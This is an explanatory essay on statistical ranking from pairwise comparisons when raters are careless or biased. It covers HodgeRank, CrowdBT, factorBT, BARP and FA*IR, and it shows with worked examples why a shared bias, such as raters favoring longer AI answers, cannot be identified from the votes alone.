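A second approach is to look for contradictions among the votes. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can match all three results. Kendall and Smith measured inconsistency by counting such circular triads. Two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circular, so a rater who clicks at random will judge about 75% of triads consistently, while a careful rater should come much closer to 100%.

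Counting triads works only if raters have compared every pair, and it treats a narrow preference like a strong one. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) proposed HodgeRank, which has neither limit. It turns the votes on each pair into a number, such as the log-odds of the vote share. Suppose the votes put A 0.4 above B, B 0.3 above C, and C 0.2 above A. These sum to 0.9 around the loop. If each number were the difference between two items' scores, the sum would be zero, because the loop ends where it began. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl, a term from vector calculus.

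HodgeRank then finds the scores that come closest to the observed preferences by least squares. If each pair has equally many votes, the fit assigns a third of the contradiction, or 0.3, to each of the three comparisons. Subtracting this leaves A ahead of B and C by 0.1, with B and C tied. The squares of the original preferences add up to 0.29, and the cyclic part accounts for 0.27 of that, or 93%, so a ranking of these three items would mean very little.

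For a longer list, the method, named after the Hodge decomposition in geometry, splits the preferences into a part that a ranking explains, a part made of cycles among three items, and a part made of longer loops. Longer loops can exist without any three-item cycle when raters have not compared every pair. If most of the contradiction lies in the three-item cycles, the order of items close together in the ranking is unreliable, but the order of items far apart is probably reliable. Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also warn that cycles are not always mistakes. Pooling the votes of three groups can produce a cycle even when each group has a consistent ranking, and one person who judges by several criteria may also produce a cycle.

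Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, used the decomposition to find individual bad votes. Their method gives each vote a correction term, whereas their later method for position bias gives one to each rater. A LASSO penalty keeps most of the vote corrections at zero. The scores first account for everything a ranking can explain, so the corrections can respond only to the cyclic part. A vote that contributes heavily to cycles is among the first to get a nonzero correction, and the analyst can then drop it.

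Xu, Xiong and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons of 16 items in which every vote followed the true order, then reversed a random share of the votes. They measured the chance that the method rated a reversed vote as more suspicious than a genuine one. This was 99.9% with 5% of the votes reversed, 98% with 30%, 78% with 45% and 50% with half. With 5,000 comparisons, the chance rose to 93% when 45% of the votes were reversed, but stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, when half were. They also tried the method on 38,400 comparisons of video quality by 209 people. Nobody knew which of those votes were errors, so they could only inspect the flagged votes and judge whether they looked wrong.

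### Why a shared bias leaves no cycles

In the earlier example, AI model A is better than B by 0.4, but a preference for length adds 0.6 to B's score. A third model, C, is 0.3 worse than B and writes answers as short as A's. The votes then put B 0.2 above A, A 0.7 above C, and B 0.9 above C. The curl is zero, since 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.9 = 0. The ranking B, A, C would therefore count as perfectly consistent under HodgeRank, although the true order is A, B, C.

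The same happens with any bias that works like a fixed bonus for each item. The apparent scores are still a set of scores, and Jiang and colleagues show that preferences derived from scores always have zero curl. For the outlier method this means that there is no cyclic part from which to pick out bad votes. (Biases that change from pair to pair can leave traces.)

### Seven raters who like long answers

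Reliability weighting can miss a shared bias or even amplify it. Suppose ten people compare five AI models, which rank A, B, C, D, E from best to worst and C, D, A, B, E from longest answers to shortest. The two rankings agree on six of the ten pairs and conflict on the four that compare A or B with C or D. Every rater judges every pair 100 times, on different questions. Seven raters choose the model with the longer answers 90% of the time, and three careful raters choose the better model 90% of the time.

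In the four conflicting pairs, the longer model gets 66% of the votes. Overall win rates are 78% for C, 62% for A, 58% for D, 42% for B and 10% for E, so the plain Bradley-Terry ranking is C, A, D, B, E. This ranking is a compromise in which the careful raters' votes keep A above D but not in first place.

CrowdBT starts from this ranking. The seven raters agree with it more often than the three careful raters do, so the first update lowers the careful raters' estimated quality. The next fit of the scores then moves D above A, which lowers their estimated quality further. The process settles on C, D, A, B, E, the exact order of length. By then the gaps between the fitted scores are so wide that a rater's η is nearly equal to the share of their votes that agree with the ranking.

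| | Each of the seven who favor length | Each of the three careful raters |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that agree with the true order | 58% | 90% |
| Votes that agree with the final ranking | 90% | 58% |
| Estimated quality η | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Pull of a vote in a close contest, compared with a perfect rater's | 80% | 16% |

The three careful raters cast 30% of the votes but have only about 8% of the total influence. BBQ would reach nearly the same result, with q at about 0.8 for the other seven raters and 0.16 for the careful three. The models that multiply the score gap have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues prove that a higher precision in their model means closer agreement with the overall ranking.

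Looking for contradictions does not help either. The majority prefers the longer model in all ten pairs, so the majority results contain no cycle. The outlier method would flag as suspect the votes that put A or B above C, and each careful rater cast 180 of them.

If seven raters were careful and three favored length, the plain ranking would be A, C, B, D, E, and weighting would correct it to A, B, C, D, E. So weighting helps correct a bias held by a minority of raters but strengthens one held by a majority. If all ten raters favored length equally, their estimated qualities would be equal, and weighting would change nothing.

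In tests on real raters, Aczel and colleagues report that BBQ's estimates of a rater's quality rise with the rater's agreement with the final ranking (the correlation is 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones). They take this as a sign that the model identifies reliable raters, but the example above would produce the same correlation, with the careful people given the lowest quality estimates. Aczel and colleagues' reference rankings are also weaker evidence than the grade levels in the reading test, because the image contest itself relied on pairwise comparisons and its judges may have shared the raters' tastes.

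Gold pairs are a partial remedy. They worked for CrowdBT in the simulation with perverse raters because the true ranking and its reverse fitted the votes equally well, so the starting point decided between them. In the example with long answers, the ranking by length fits the votes much better than the true one, and a program that uses gold pairs only to choose its starting point may well return to it. Keeping each rater's η fixed at the value measured on gold pairs would be safer, provided that the shorter answer is the better one in some of those pairs. The correct order of the gold pairs also has to come from somewhere other than the crowd. Chen and colleagues suggest that, without an expert, an analyst could treat a pair as gold when more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. If nearly everyone prefers long answers, some of the pairs that pass this test will have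 a longer, worse answer marked as the better one.

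## Modelling raters' leanings toward features and groups, 2019 to 2024

In the example of the seven raters who like long answers, reliability weighting fails because it uses only how often each rater agrees with the ranking and has no information about which answers are long. Two later models add this kind of information. FactorBT, from 2019, models raters' leanings toward features of a comparison that should not matter, such as an item's position on the screen or its background design. BARP, from 2024, models their leanings toward groups of items, such as photographs of men and photographs of women. Both require the analyst to name the suspected feature or group in advance.

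### Raters who sometimes follow a feature

Bugakova and colleagues, who worked at the Russian search company Yandex, assume that a rater either judges the items or reacts to something irrelevant. In their model, factorBT, a rater judges with probability q:

P(rater picks A over B) = q·p + (1 − q)·b

Here p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance that A beats B, and b is the chance that A wins on irrelevant features alone. Each feature gets a number x, which is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. Each rater has a sensitivity r to each feature, which is positive for a liking and negative for a dislike. Then

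b = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + …)))

If the two items don't differ in any of these features, b is ½ and the rater in effect chooses at random. BBQ assumes b is ½ for every pair, so it amounts to factorBT without the features.

Suppose a rater judges the items in 70% of comparisons. In the other 30%, the rater leans left with a sensitivity of 2, which means picking the left item 88% of the time. If A wins 60% of the judged comparisons, this rater picks A 68% of the time when A is on the left and 46% of the time when it is on the right.

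The rater's choice also helps to estimate whether they were judging the items or following their lean. If A is on the left and the rater picks it, the chance that they were judging is 0.42 / 0.684, or 61%. If they pick B, on the right, the chance is 0.28 / 0.316, or 89%. The fit multiplies each vote's influence on the scores by this chance, so a vote against the rater's own lean counts for more. CrowdBT cannot distinguish between a rater's votes in this way. It gives a rater who always clicks left a quality near 0.5 and so ignores their votes, which is appropriate for that rater. FactorBT's advantage should therefore come from raters who follow their lean only some of the time.

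The program adjusts the scores, the q's and the sensitivities together to make the votes as probable as possible. Like CrowdBT, it adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps the scores from becoming extreme when there are few comparisons. The result depends on the starting values. All scores start at zero, and raters who always gave the same answer start with a lower chance of judging.

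In principle, factorBT with length as its only feature can recover the true order of the five models, even though seven of the ten raters favor long answers. With q near 0 and a sensitivity of 2.2, each of the seven picks the longer answer 90% of the time, as in the example. With q = 0.8, no sensitivity to length and widely spaced scores, each of the three careful raters picks the better model in 0.8 + 0.2 × ½, or 90%, of cases. No other order fits the votes as well, so the best fit is the true order. This depends on the careful raters, because if all ten chose by length alone, their votes would contain no information about quality.

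### How factorBT performed

Bugakova and colleagues first simulated 100 raters and 100 items, with 400 pairs and ten raters per pair. Each pair had two irrelevant features, which raters followed in about half of their choices. The fitted item scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores, but the estimates of raters' sensitivity to the two features had correlations of only 0.50 and 0.47 with the true values.

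They also report a ranking accuracy of 0.51, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.92. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in the right order, so a random ranking would score about 0.50, and a correlation of 0.92 would normally go with about 0.87. Since Bugakova and colleagues describe the ranking as close to the true one, the 0.51 is probably an error. The simulation was also easy in one respect, because the true scores were whole numbers from 0 to 99 and a gap of 5 already gave the better item a 99% chance of being chosen. Raters who judged the items were therefore almost always right.

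The second test used a version of Chen and colleagues' reading-difficulty data with 490 texts, 624 raters and 13,856 comparisons. Bugakova and colleagues added artificial raters who always chose the first text, increasing their number in steps until it matched the number of real raters. Each artificial rater made 22 comparisons, the average for a real rater. FactorBT was the only method whose accuracy remained stable. The 2016 linear model with a position term for each rater was among those that did worse. FactorBT was also the most accurate method without artificial raters, which Bugakova and colleagues took as a sign of position bias among the real raters.

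A later test on much the same data does not support that last result. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, found that factorBT ordered 69.5% of text pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for CrowdBT and 68.0% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. Raters in their version of the data made about 19 comparisons each, which is few for estimating both a rater's carelessness and their leanings.

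The last two tests compared search engines, and in each, one side was better by design. Raters saw two pages of search results and picked the more relevant one. In the first test, the pages were Google's first page of results and Yandex's fifth for the same query, so Google should win. The pages did not name the search engine, but some raters could guess it from the fonts or layout. These raters may have favored Yandex because they worked through its crowdsourcing platform, Toloka. The test had 194 raters, who made 2,660 comparisons on 133 queries. For each method, Bugakova and colleagues averaged over all queries the estimated chance that Google's page wins, and counted the method as correct if the average was above 50%. They then added left-clicking raters as before. Google stayed ahead throughout only under factorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model, and only factorBT's estimate was stable.

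The second test used 2,500 comparisons on 125 queries. Each compared Yandex's results for a query with Google's results for a spoiled version of it, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so Yandex should win. This time half of the artificial raters always clicked left and the other half always chose Yandex. Only factorBT and CrowdBT produced the right winner, and CrowdBT looked more stable, although it has no term for any bias. With only one kind of artificial rater, factorBT was stable again.

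Bugakova and colleagues leave this result for further study. One likely reason for it is that Yandex was the better side. CrowdBT would rate the artificial Yandex supporters as excellent raters because they agreed with the ranking, while factorBT would discount their votes. Artificial supporters of the worse side would have been a harder test for CrowdBT.

### Raters who see one group as better

FactorBT describes a bias that replaces judgment. A mildly prejudiced recruiter may instead read both applications and judge one to be slightly worse than it is. BARP (Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons) models this second kind of bias. Antonio Ferrara and four colleagues published it in 2024, and Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), includes the full paper.

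BARP gives each rater a constant θ, which the rater in effect adds to the score of every item in one group. Let h be 1 for items in that group and 0 for all others, and let d again be A's score minus B's. Then

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + θ(h_A − h_B))))

If both items belong to the same group, θ cancels. If only A is in the group, the rater sees a gap of d + θ, and if only B is, a gap of d − θ. This is the 1977 order effect with group membership in place of position and a separate constant for each rater. The analyst can choose either group as the reference, because θ can be positive or negative.

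BARP uses the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, with each rater's perceived scores in place of the true ones. An item's perceived score is its own score, plus the rater's θ if the item is in the group. BARP starts with all scores and θ's at zero and alternates between two steps. The first holds the θ's fixed, raises the score of each item that has won more often than the model predicts, and lowers the others. The second holds the scores fixed and adjusts each rater's θ using that rater's pairs with one item in the group and one outside it. The θ goes up if the group's items won more of these pairs than the scores predict. BARP repeats the steps until almost nothing changes, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

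If a rater compares 30 pairs, each a man and a woman with equal scores, and picks the man 20 times, θ for men is ln(20/10), or about 0.7.

With more than two groups, each rater needs one fewer constant than there are groups. Ferrara also allows an extra constant for a combination of groups, such as Black women, whom raters may treat differently than the separate constants for race and gender would predict.

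### Replacing a judgment and shifting it

factorBT and BARP can make similar predictions for close contests but different ones for one-sided contests. Suppose a rater favors a group that includes B but not A. Under factorBT, the rater might judge A against B 60% of the time and otherwise always pick B. Under BARP, the rater might always judge A against B but add 0.85 to B's score.

| A's true lead over B | Unbiased rater picks B | Bias replaces judgment | Bias shifts judgment |
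|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 27% | 56% | 46% |
| 3 | 5% | 43% | 10% |

When A is 3 points better, the rater whose judgment is sometimes replaced still picks B 43% of the time, while the other rater picks B only 10% of the time. An analyst who knows which pairs are one-sided can use them to tell which model fits the raters better.

The table also helps to explain what happens when a rater's bias shifts judgments but the analyst fits the wrong model, factorBT. The rater picks B only 10% of the time at a gap of 3, so an analyst using factorBT can attribute at most about 6% of this rater's choices to the group. That would turn an even contest into 53 against 47, but the actual split is 70 against 30, so most of the bias stays in the scores.

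Ferrara's simulation had 100 items, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, with both groups' true scores drawn from the same distribution. Fifty raters each compared 100 random pairs. The raters' average bias grew in one series of runs, while in another it stayed at zero and the differences between raters grew. The rankings from the Bradley-Terry model, CrowdBT and factorBT became less accurate in both series, but BARP's accuracy hardly changed.

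According to Ferrara, CrowdBT and factorBT are designed to detect raters who sometimes answer at random. As the average bias grew, they detected no such raters and produced much the same ranking as the Bradley-Terry model. As the differences between raters grew, both models misclassified the most biased raters as deliberately reversing their answers, which made their rankings worse.

BARP also recovered individual raters' biases, with a typical error of about 0.5 when the biases ranged from −5 to 5. A bias of 5 is extreme, since a rater with that bias picks the favored group in 99% of comparisons between equally matched items. The total number of comparisons affected accuracy most. For a given total, accuracy was slightly better with fewer raters who each made more comparisons, because this gives a better estimate of each rater's bias.

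The simulation favors BARP because the artificial raters followed BARP's formula exactly. It shows that the program works when its assumptions hold, and that the older models don't handle this kind of bias well. Testing whether real raters behave this way would require real votes.

### Judging people's ages from photographs

Ferrara used a public dataset in which people look at two faces and pick the older person. It has 9,150 photographs, 250,249 pairs and 4,091 raters, and only one rater judged each pair. The paper that introduced it, *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (2021), reports no specific difference in how well ranking methods did on photographs of men and of women. That comparison could not have revealed a bias between the sexes, because a rater who sees all men as older than they are can still order the men correctly among themselves.

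BARP's estimates of the raters' gender bias formed a bell curve with an average close to zero. Some raters tended to see men as older, and others tended to see women as older. Ferrara checked these estimates against the true ages, which BARP had not used. Raters with a high estimate for men more often picked the man when the woman was older, and raters with a low estimate more often made the opposite mistake. In same-sex pairs, the estimated bias had no visible relation to the error rate.

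This is what one would expect if the biases were real, but part of the pattern is automatic. The estimates and the errors come from the same votes. A rater who happens to pick the man a few times too often, by pure chance, gets both a higher estimate and more errors of that kind. Chance matters here because an average rater saw only about 61 pairs, of which perhaps 30 were mixed. With 30 mixed pairs, the standard error of θ is at least 0.37. It would be more convincing to estimate each rater's bias from half of their votes and count the errors in the other half. (Ferrara reads the constants as years of age, but they are on the score scale, which has no fixed relation to years.)

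Correcting for these biases barely improved the ranking. In Shejole and colleagues' test, BARP ordered 79.08% of the face pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the Bradley-Terry model, 79.16% for factorBT and 79.17% for CrowdBT. The gain should be small when the raters' biases largely cancel out. The dataset's creators had also removed raters who failed control questions about people of very different ages. This would have removed many raters who answered from bias alone, but few whose bias only shifted their judgment.

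Shejole and colleagues also added artificial raters to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always chose one side, some deliberately gave the wrong answer, and a last set mixed all three. The models that multiply the score gap by a rater's precision were the most robust, followed by CrowdBT and factorBT. BARP and the Bradley-Terry model lost a lot of accuracy, which is unsurprising for BARP because it has no way to represent a careless rater. A dataset may contain both careless and prejudiced raters.

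Some evidence also suggests that the average bias in the face data was not zero. The dataset's creators had acknowledged that many of its age and gender labels were wrong. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, corrected the labels using actors' dates of birth and kept equal numbers of men and women at each age, 2,403 of each in total. In these data, raters tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. BARP had found an average bias close to zero without access to the true ages. Whether votes alone can reveal an average bias is a separate, mathematical question.

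### Law students and the meaning of bias

Ferrara's second real example uses data on 1,000 American law students. Three measures serve as the raters instead of people: the law school admission test, the undergraduate grade average and first-year grades. In each measure's 10,000 pairwise comparisons, the student with the higher number wins. BARP then estimates each measure's bias by gender and by race (white or non-white).

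| | Admission test | Undergraduate grades | First-year grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.334 | −0.358 | 0.074 |
| Race | −1.532 | −0.728 | −1.786 |

For gender, the estimates are small and nearly cancel out, and BARP's ranking is similar to the Bradley-Terry ranking. For race, the estimates are large and all have the same sign. The Bradley-Terry model ranks white students systematically higher, and so does factorBT to some extent. BARP brings the two groups closer together.

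"Bias" is a questionable word for what BARP removes here. The comparisons contain no misjudgment, because each one correctly picks the student with the higher test score. The estimates describe a difference in scores between the groups, which BARP attributes to the raters. Ferrara cites unequal access to education as a reason to correct for this difference, and openly assumes that true ability should not differ systematically between the groups. If society has caused real differences, Ferrara writes, the method can still serve as a corrective. But it then ranks students by what they might have achieved under fairer conditions, rather than by their present performance. A scholarship committee might prefer that ranking, while someone predicting next year's grades would want one based on present performance.

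### Repairing the finished ranking

BARP requires a record of which rater cast each vote, which many datasets lack. An alternative is to leave the votes alone and adjust the finished ranking until each group has enough members near the top. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) proposed a widely used method for this. It was designed for lists such as job search results, but it works on any ranking.

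The user of FA\*IR names a protected group and a minimum share for it, such as 40%. FA\*IR counts a ranking as fair if it could plausibly have come from filling each place by a weighted coin toss, with a 40% chance of a protected candidate. For every top part of the list (the top one, the top two and so on), it calculates the probability that such tosses would give that few protected candidates or fewer. If any of these probabilities is 10% or less, the list fails. At a 40% share, a list needs at least one protected candidate in the first five places and two in the first nine.

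Zehlike and colleagues give an example from XING, a job site used mainly in German-speaking countries. In a search for copywriters, the only woman in the top ten was seventh, so the list fails FA\*IR's rule at fifth place. To repair it, FA\*IR puts the women and the men in two lists, each in its original order, and fills the places from the top. Where the rule requires another woman, it takes the next one from the women's list. Otherwise, it takes the better of the two candidates at the top of the lists. The woman in seventh place would move up to fifth, and the next woman in the full list would enter the top ten in ninth place.

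Testing every top part of a long list gives a fair ranking many chances to fail by accident, so the method uses a stricter limit for each test. To keep the overall risk at 10% for a list of 100 and a share of 50%, the limit is about 2%. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) refines the test further for small pools, in which each choice changes who is left. Suppose 10 of 20 candidates are women. The coin-toss rule would require three women in the top ten, but a random draw of ten from this pool would include three or fewer women only 9% of the time. The refined rule therefore requires four.

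FA\*IR never changes the order within a group. If raters' errors have put the women in the wrong order relative to one another, the repaired ranking keeps those errors. The method also cannot detect whether bias caused a group's low position. Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to know that the outcome rests on unreasonable grounds, and to take the minimum share from a law or a voluntary commitment. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of such methods, notes that FA\*IR assumes group differences in scores are an artifact of different circumstances.

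### What repair does to accuracy

In *Fair Pairs*, Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024) tested whether such methods bring a ranking closer to the truth, and they extended the work in a 2026 paper. They simulated 400 people in two groups of equal size with the same distribution of skill, then lowered the skill that raters perceived in one group. With this bias, the favored group won 75% of the comparisons between the groups. In each of 500 rounds, the program picked 80 people, paired them and simulated the votes.

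FA\*IR made the rankings considerably more accurate. Combining it with GNNRank, a neural network that places people close together if they win and lose against the same opponents, gave the lowest error. The best minimum share was above the disfavored group's true share of 50%, and the 2024 paper used 60%. The higher setting probably works better because FA\*IR's test tolerates some shortfall. At 50% it requires only four members of the group in the top twelve, and at 60% it requires five.

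Fairness-Aware PageRank, a method first designed for ranking web pages, also did well. It treats comparisons as links between people and gives both groups the same total score. It placed slightly too many members of the disfavored group near the top, but its errors were about equally large for both groups, which was not always true of GNNRank with FA\*IR. A third method, EPIRA, uses as few swaps as possible to make both groups about equally visible. It succeeded, but did not make the ranking more accurate.

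Ahnert and colleagues also tried comparing members of the disfavored group more often. With RankCentrality, a method that ranks people by a random walk over the comparisons, this seemed to remove the group's disadvantage at the top. But the extra comparisons had pushed the group's members toward both ends of the ranking, and the effect faded as more votes came in. Choosing people for comparison by their earlier success made the ranking less accurate for the disfavored group.

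The gains in accuracy depend on the simulation having given both groups equal skill, so that any method that moves the groups toward equal positions also moves the ranking closer to the true one. Ahnert and colleagues call this assumption "We're All Equal". If it is false, the same adjustment creates errors. The women in the face dataset were on average younger than the men, so a rule that requires equal numbers of women and men among the oldest faces would rank some younger women above older men.

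The face data show this problem and a second one. In the 2024 version, with 3,430 men and 2,693 women, Fairness-Aware PageRank ranked the faces less accurately than methods that ignore gender. Ahnert and colleagues attributed this partly to the age difference between the men and women. For the 2026 version, they balanced the ages so that the assumption of equal true scores held, but Fairness-Aware PageRank still did worse. They explain that the raters' bias against women was much smaller than in the simulation, so the method corrected too much. Even when true scores are equal, this kind of correction therefore has to match the size of the bias.

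FA\*IR's good results in this comparison come entirely from simulated votes. The available software handles at most 400 items, too few to test it on the face data.

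## Which biases the comparisons alone can reveal

BARP and factorBT try to infer raters' biases from the votes. This is possible for some biases, but others are not identifiable, like the direction of the ranking in CrowdBT. Under the usual definition, given in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2024), a model is identifiable if no two sets of values for its unknowns predict the same probabilities for all the comparisons in the data.

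### Two explanations for the same votes

If AI model B writes longer answers than model A and wins 62% of the votes, its answers may be 0.5 better on the score scale, or they may be equally good and every rater adds 0.5 for length.

Adding more AI models to the comparison doesn't help. Let s be a model's true score, let x be 1 if it writes long answers and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the bonus that raters give for length. Then

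ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s_A − s_B + c(x_A − x_B)

Now add any number t to the score of every model that writes long answers, and subtract t from c. The right-hand side becomes

(s_A + t·x_A) − (s_B + t·x_B) + (c − t)(x_A − x_B)

The terms with t cancel, so the probability stays the same for every pair, however many models there are. The votes determine only the apparent score, s + c·x.

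In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, A's apparent score was 0.2 below B's. Each row of this table fits those votes equally well:

| Raters' bonus for length | A's true lead over B | A's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 45% |

An analyst can still say that A is the better model if the bonus is larger than 0.2. This is worth reporting because readers may have their own idea of how much raters like long answers.

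Standard tests for choosing between statistical models don't help either. Dong and colleagues prove that adding fixed features of the items, such as their typical length, never improves the fit. Criteria such as Akaike's, which reward a good fit and penalize extra unknowns, therefore cannot favor a model with a length term, however large the length bias is.

### Features that change between comparisons

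Position bias is identifiable because the same item can come first in one comparison and second in another. If A's log-odds of beating B are 0.9 when A comes first and −0.1 when A comes second, A's lead is the average, 0.4, and the order effect is half the difference, 0.5. Dong and colleagues treat home advantage in sport the same way.

Their general condition is that the comparisons link all the items and the features vary in a way that no set of item scores could imitate. With one feature and three items, the condition holds if the differences in the feature around the loop, added up as HodgeRank adds up preferences, do not sum to zero. A feature that is fixed for each item always sums to zero. Suppose instead that B's answer is one unit longer than A's when those two meet, C's is one unit longer than B's, and A's is one unit longer than C's. The differences add up to 3. If the three models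 are equally good and raters add 0.5 per unit of length, each longer answer wins 62% of the time and the preferences add up to 1.5. No set of scores can produce that total, so dividing it by 3 gives the bonus of 0.5 per unit.

The effect of length can be partly identified from the votes when each model's answers vary in length from one question to the next. Style control on AI leaderboards uses this variation to estimate how raters respond to length when the models' scores are held fixed. The votes alone can't establish whether that response is a bias, because a model's longer answers may also be its better ones.

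With many features, even this variation may not be enough, so *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) also assumes that only some of the features affect the outcome. For fixed features, *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) instead assumes that the features fully explain the scores of most items and that only a few items have an additional score of their own. This assumption determines the effect of length, but again leaves open whether long answers win because they are better or because raters like them.

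### The average bias in BARP

In BARP, a rater with bias θ toward a group perceives an item of that group with score s as having the score s + θ. If we add t to the score of every item in the group and subtract t from every rater's θ, the perceived score is (s + t) + (θ − t) = s + θ, so the comparison probabilities and the likelihood don't change.

Suppose three recruiters have biases of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 in favor of men, and the male and female applicants are equally qualified on average. The recruiters' choices would look the same if their biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and the men were better qualified by 0.7 on average. With enough comparisons, the analyst can learn that the third recruiter favors men by 1.0 more than the first does. The analyst can also learn how the men rank among themselves and how the women rank among themselves, but not the recruiters' average bias or the average difference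 in qualifications between the men and the women.

Ferrara acknowledges that it is "often difficult" to tell whether a difference comes from the raters or from the groups' skills. For the average bias, the algebra shows that this is impossible from the votes alone. A program that gives the right answer in the first version of the recruiter example must give the wrong answer in the second, because it receives the same votes in both.

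BARP's simulations nevertheless appear to recover an average bias, since the ranking stayed accurate as that average grew. Ferrara also reports accurate estimates when the biases came from an exponential distribution, which normally has an average above zero. (The test with biases between −5 and 5 is less surprising, since those average out at about zero.)

The votes cannot have determined the average, so it must have come from the way the program searches. BARP starts at zero and maximizes the likelihood by alternately updating the scores and the θ's. The starting point and the update steps affect the result because many combinations of scores and θ's share the maximum likelihood, and BARP stops at the first one it reaches.

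A simplified version of the search shows how much its route can affect the answer. Suppose the steps are very small and proportional to the slope, with the same ratio for the scores and the θ's. Then the sum of one group's scores minus the sum of all the θ's never changes. With the groups of 30 and 70 items and the 50 raters in Ferrara's simulation, a program that starts from zero would attribute only about 30% of a shared bias to the raters and the rest to the items. Larger steps for the θ's would increase the raters' share. BARP computes the two kinds of step separately, and Ferrara calls the method "flexible" about how they are computed. With a single peak, this choice would be harmless, but here it can change the answer.

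The simulation gave both groups the same distribution of true scores, so attributing the whole gap to the raters would look like a success. The same attribution would be wrong if the groups had really differed and the raters had been unbiased.

Ferrara reports that runs from different starting values gave almost equivalent results. This is less reassuring if the program drew those values at random around zero, because the average across 50 raters would then be close to zero in every run. Starting every θ at 3 would be a better test.

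The same problem affects BARP's results on real data. For the law students, the three estimated race biases averaged about −1.35. Adding 1.35 to each gives −0.18, 0.62 and −0.44, which fits the comparisons equally well if the students' scores shift to compensate. The comparisons do show that the race biases of undergraduate grades and first-year grades differ by about 1.06. For the photographs of faces, BARP's average bias of nearly zero is weak evidence that the raters were unbiased on average. Ahnert and colleagues needed the actors' dates of birth to detect a bias.

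FactorBT partly avoids this problem because it models bias as replacing the rater's judgment in some comparisons, not as adding to an answer's score. If every rater picks the longer answer without reading in 30% of comparisons, the longer answer gets at least 30% of the votes, however bad it is. Adding a constant to the scores can't produce this minimum. But the analyst has to trust the assumed shape of the curve relating score differences to win probabilities, and needs many pairs in which one answer is much better to detect the minimum.

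### What a correction assumes

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied these limits for AI models that act as raters. They proved that the comparisons determine the apparent scores and the position effect, but not how much of each score reflects quality and how much reflects a bias tied to a fixed feature of the items. They acknowledge that the theorem would not surprise a psychometrician, but they object that people who correct AI judges report the size of the bias as if they had measured it.

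Software returns a number anyway because it includes a prior, here the assumption that scores and biases are probably not far from zero. Xu, Zeng and colleagues work out which split this prior selects:

estimated c = Cov(apparent score, x) / (Var(x) + a small constant)

The numerator is the covariance, which measures how much apparent scores and length rise together. The program treats this shared variation as bias. If x is either 0 or 1 and the constant is negligible, the estimate is the average apparent score of the long answers minus that of the short ones. With their settings and 30 answers, half of them long, the estimate would be about 99% of that difference, so the correction makes long and short answers almost equal on average. Ferrara makes the same assumption about groups of people.

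It was true by construction in their main experiment. Each of the 30 answers in a set consisted of six statements about the Moon, each true or false, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half of the answers, chosen independently of quality, also had empty but authoritative-sounding clauses. The test was to find the five answers with no false statements. For the five competent but biased judges, the ordinary model found between 50% and 80% of these answers, and the corrected model found 20 to 32 percentage points more. Regressing length out of the finished scores worked equally well, as expected from the formula.

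The correction can do harm when longer items tend to be better. This was the case in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, where the share of top summaries correctly identified fell from 52% to 43% after correction. In simulations, the benefit shrank as the correlation between length and quality rose, and the correction became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60. That point depended mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of items, so analysts can't reuse it as a threshold.

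Correcting an unbiased judge also makes the ranking less accurate. In a simulation with such a judge, the ordinary model found 86% of the top items and the corrected model found 79%. Length was not systematically related to quality in this simulation, but in a small set the long answers will be somewhat better or worse by chance. With 30 items and the simulation's spread of quality, this chance difference is typically about 0.46, and the correction removes most of it as if it were bias.

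All fifteen judges in the main experiment were AI systems, so the sizes of their biases are weak evidence of how large people's biases are. The algebra still applies to people, because it requires only that a bias add a fixed amount to an item's score. Xu, Zeng and colleagues trace the problem and its remedies to older work on human test results and on surveys that follow the same people over time.

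### Reviewers who disagree about politics

In both models so far, the analyst names the suspected feature in advance. One might hope to do better by letting a program discover how raters differ. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, show that the same ambiguity remains. They studied the method behind Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write fact-checking notes on posts and other volunteers rate the notes. These are ratings of single notes, not paired choices. The core of the method assumes that

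rating = note's quality + reviewer's ideology × note's leaning

It estimates all three quantities from the ratings (along with some constants that don't affect the argument). Negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right, so a reviewer gives extra credit to notes from their own side. In an example by Gamba and colleagues, note A has quality 0.8 and leans left (−1), while note B has quality 0.6 and leans right (+1). Three reviewers would rate them as follows:

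| Reviewer's ideology | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

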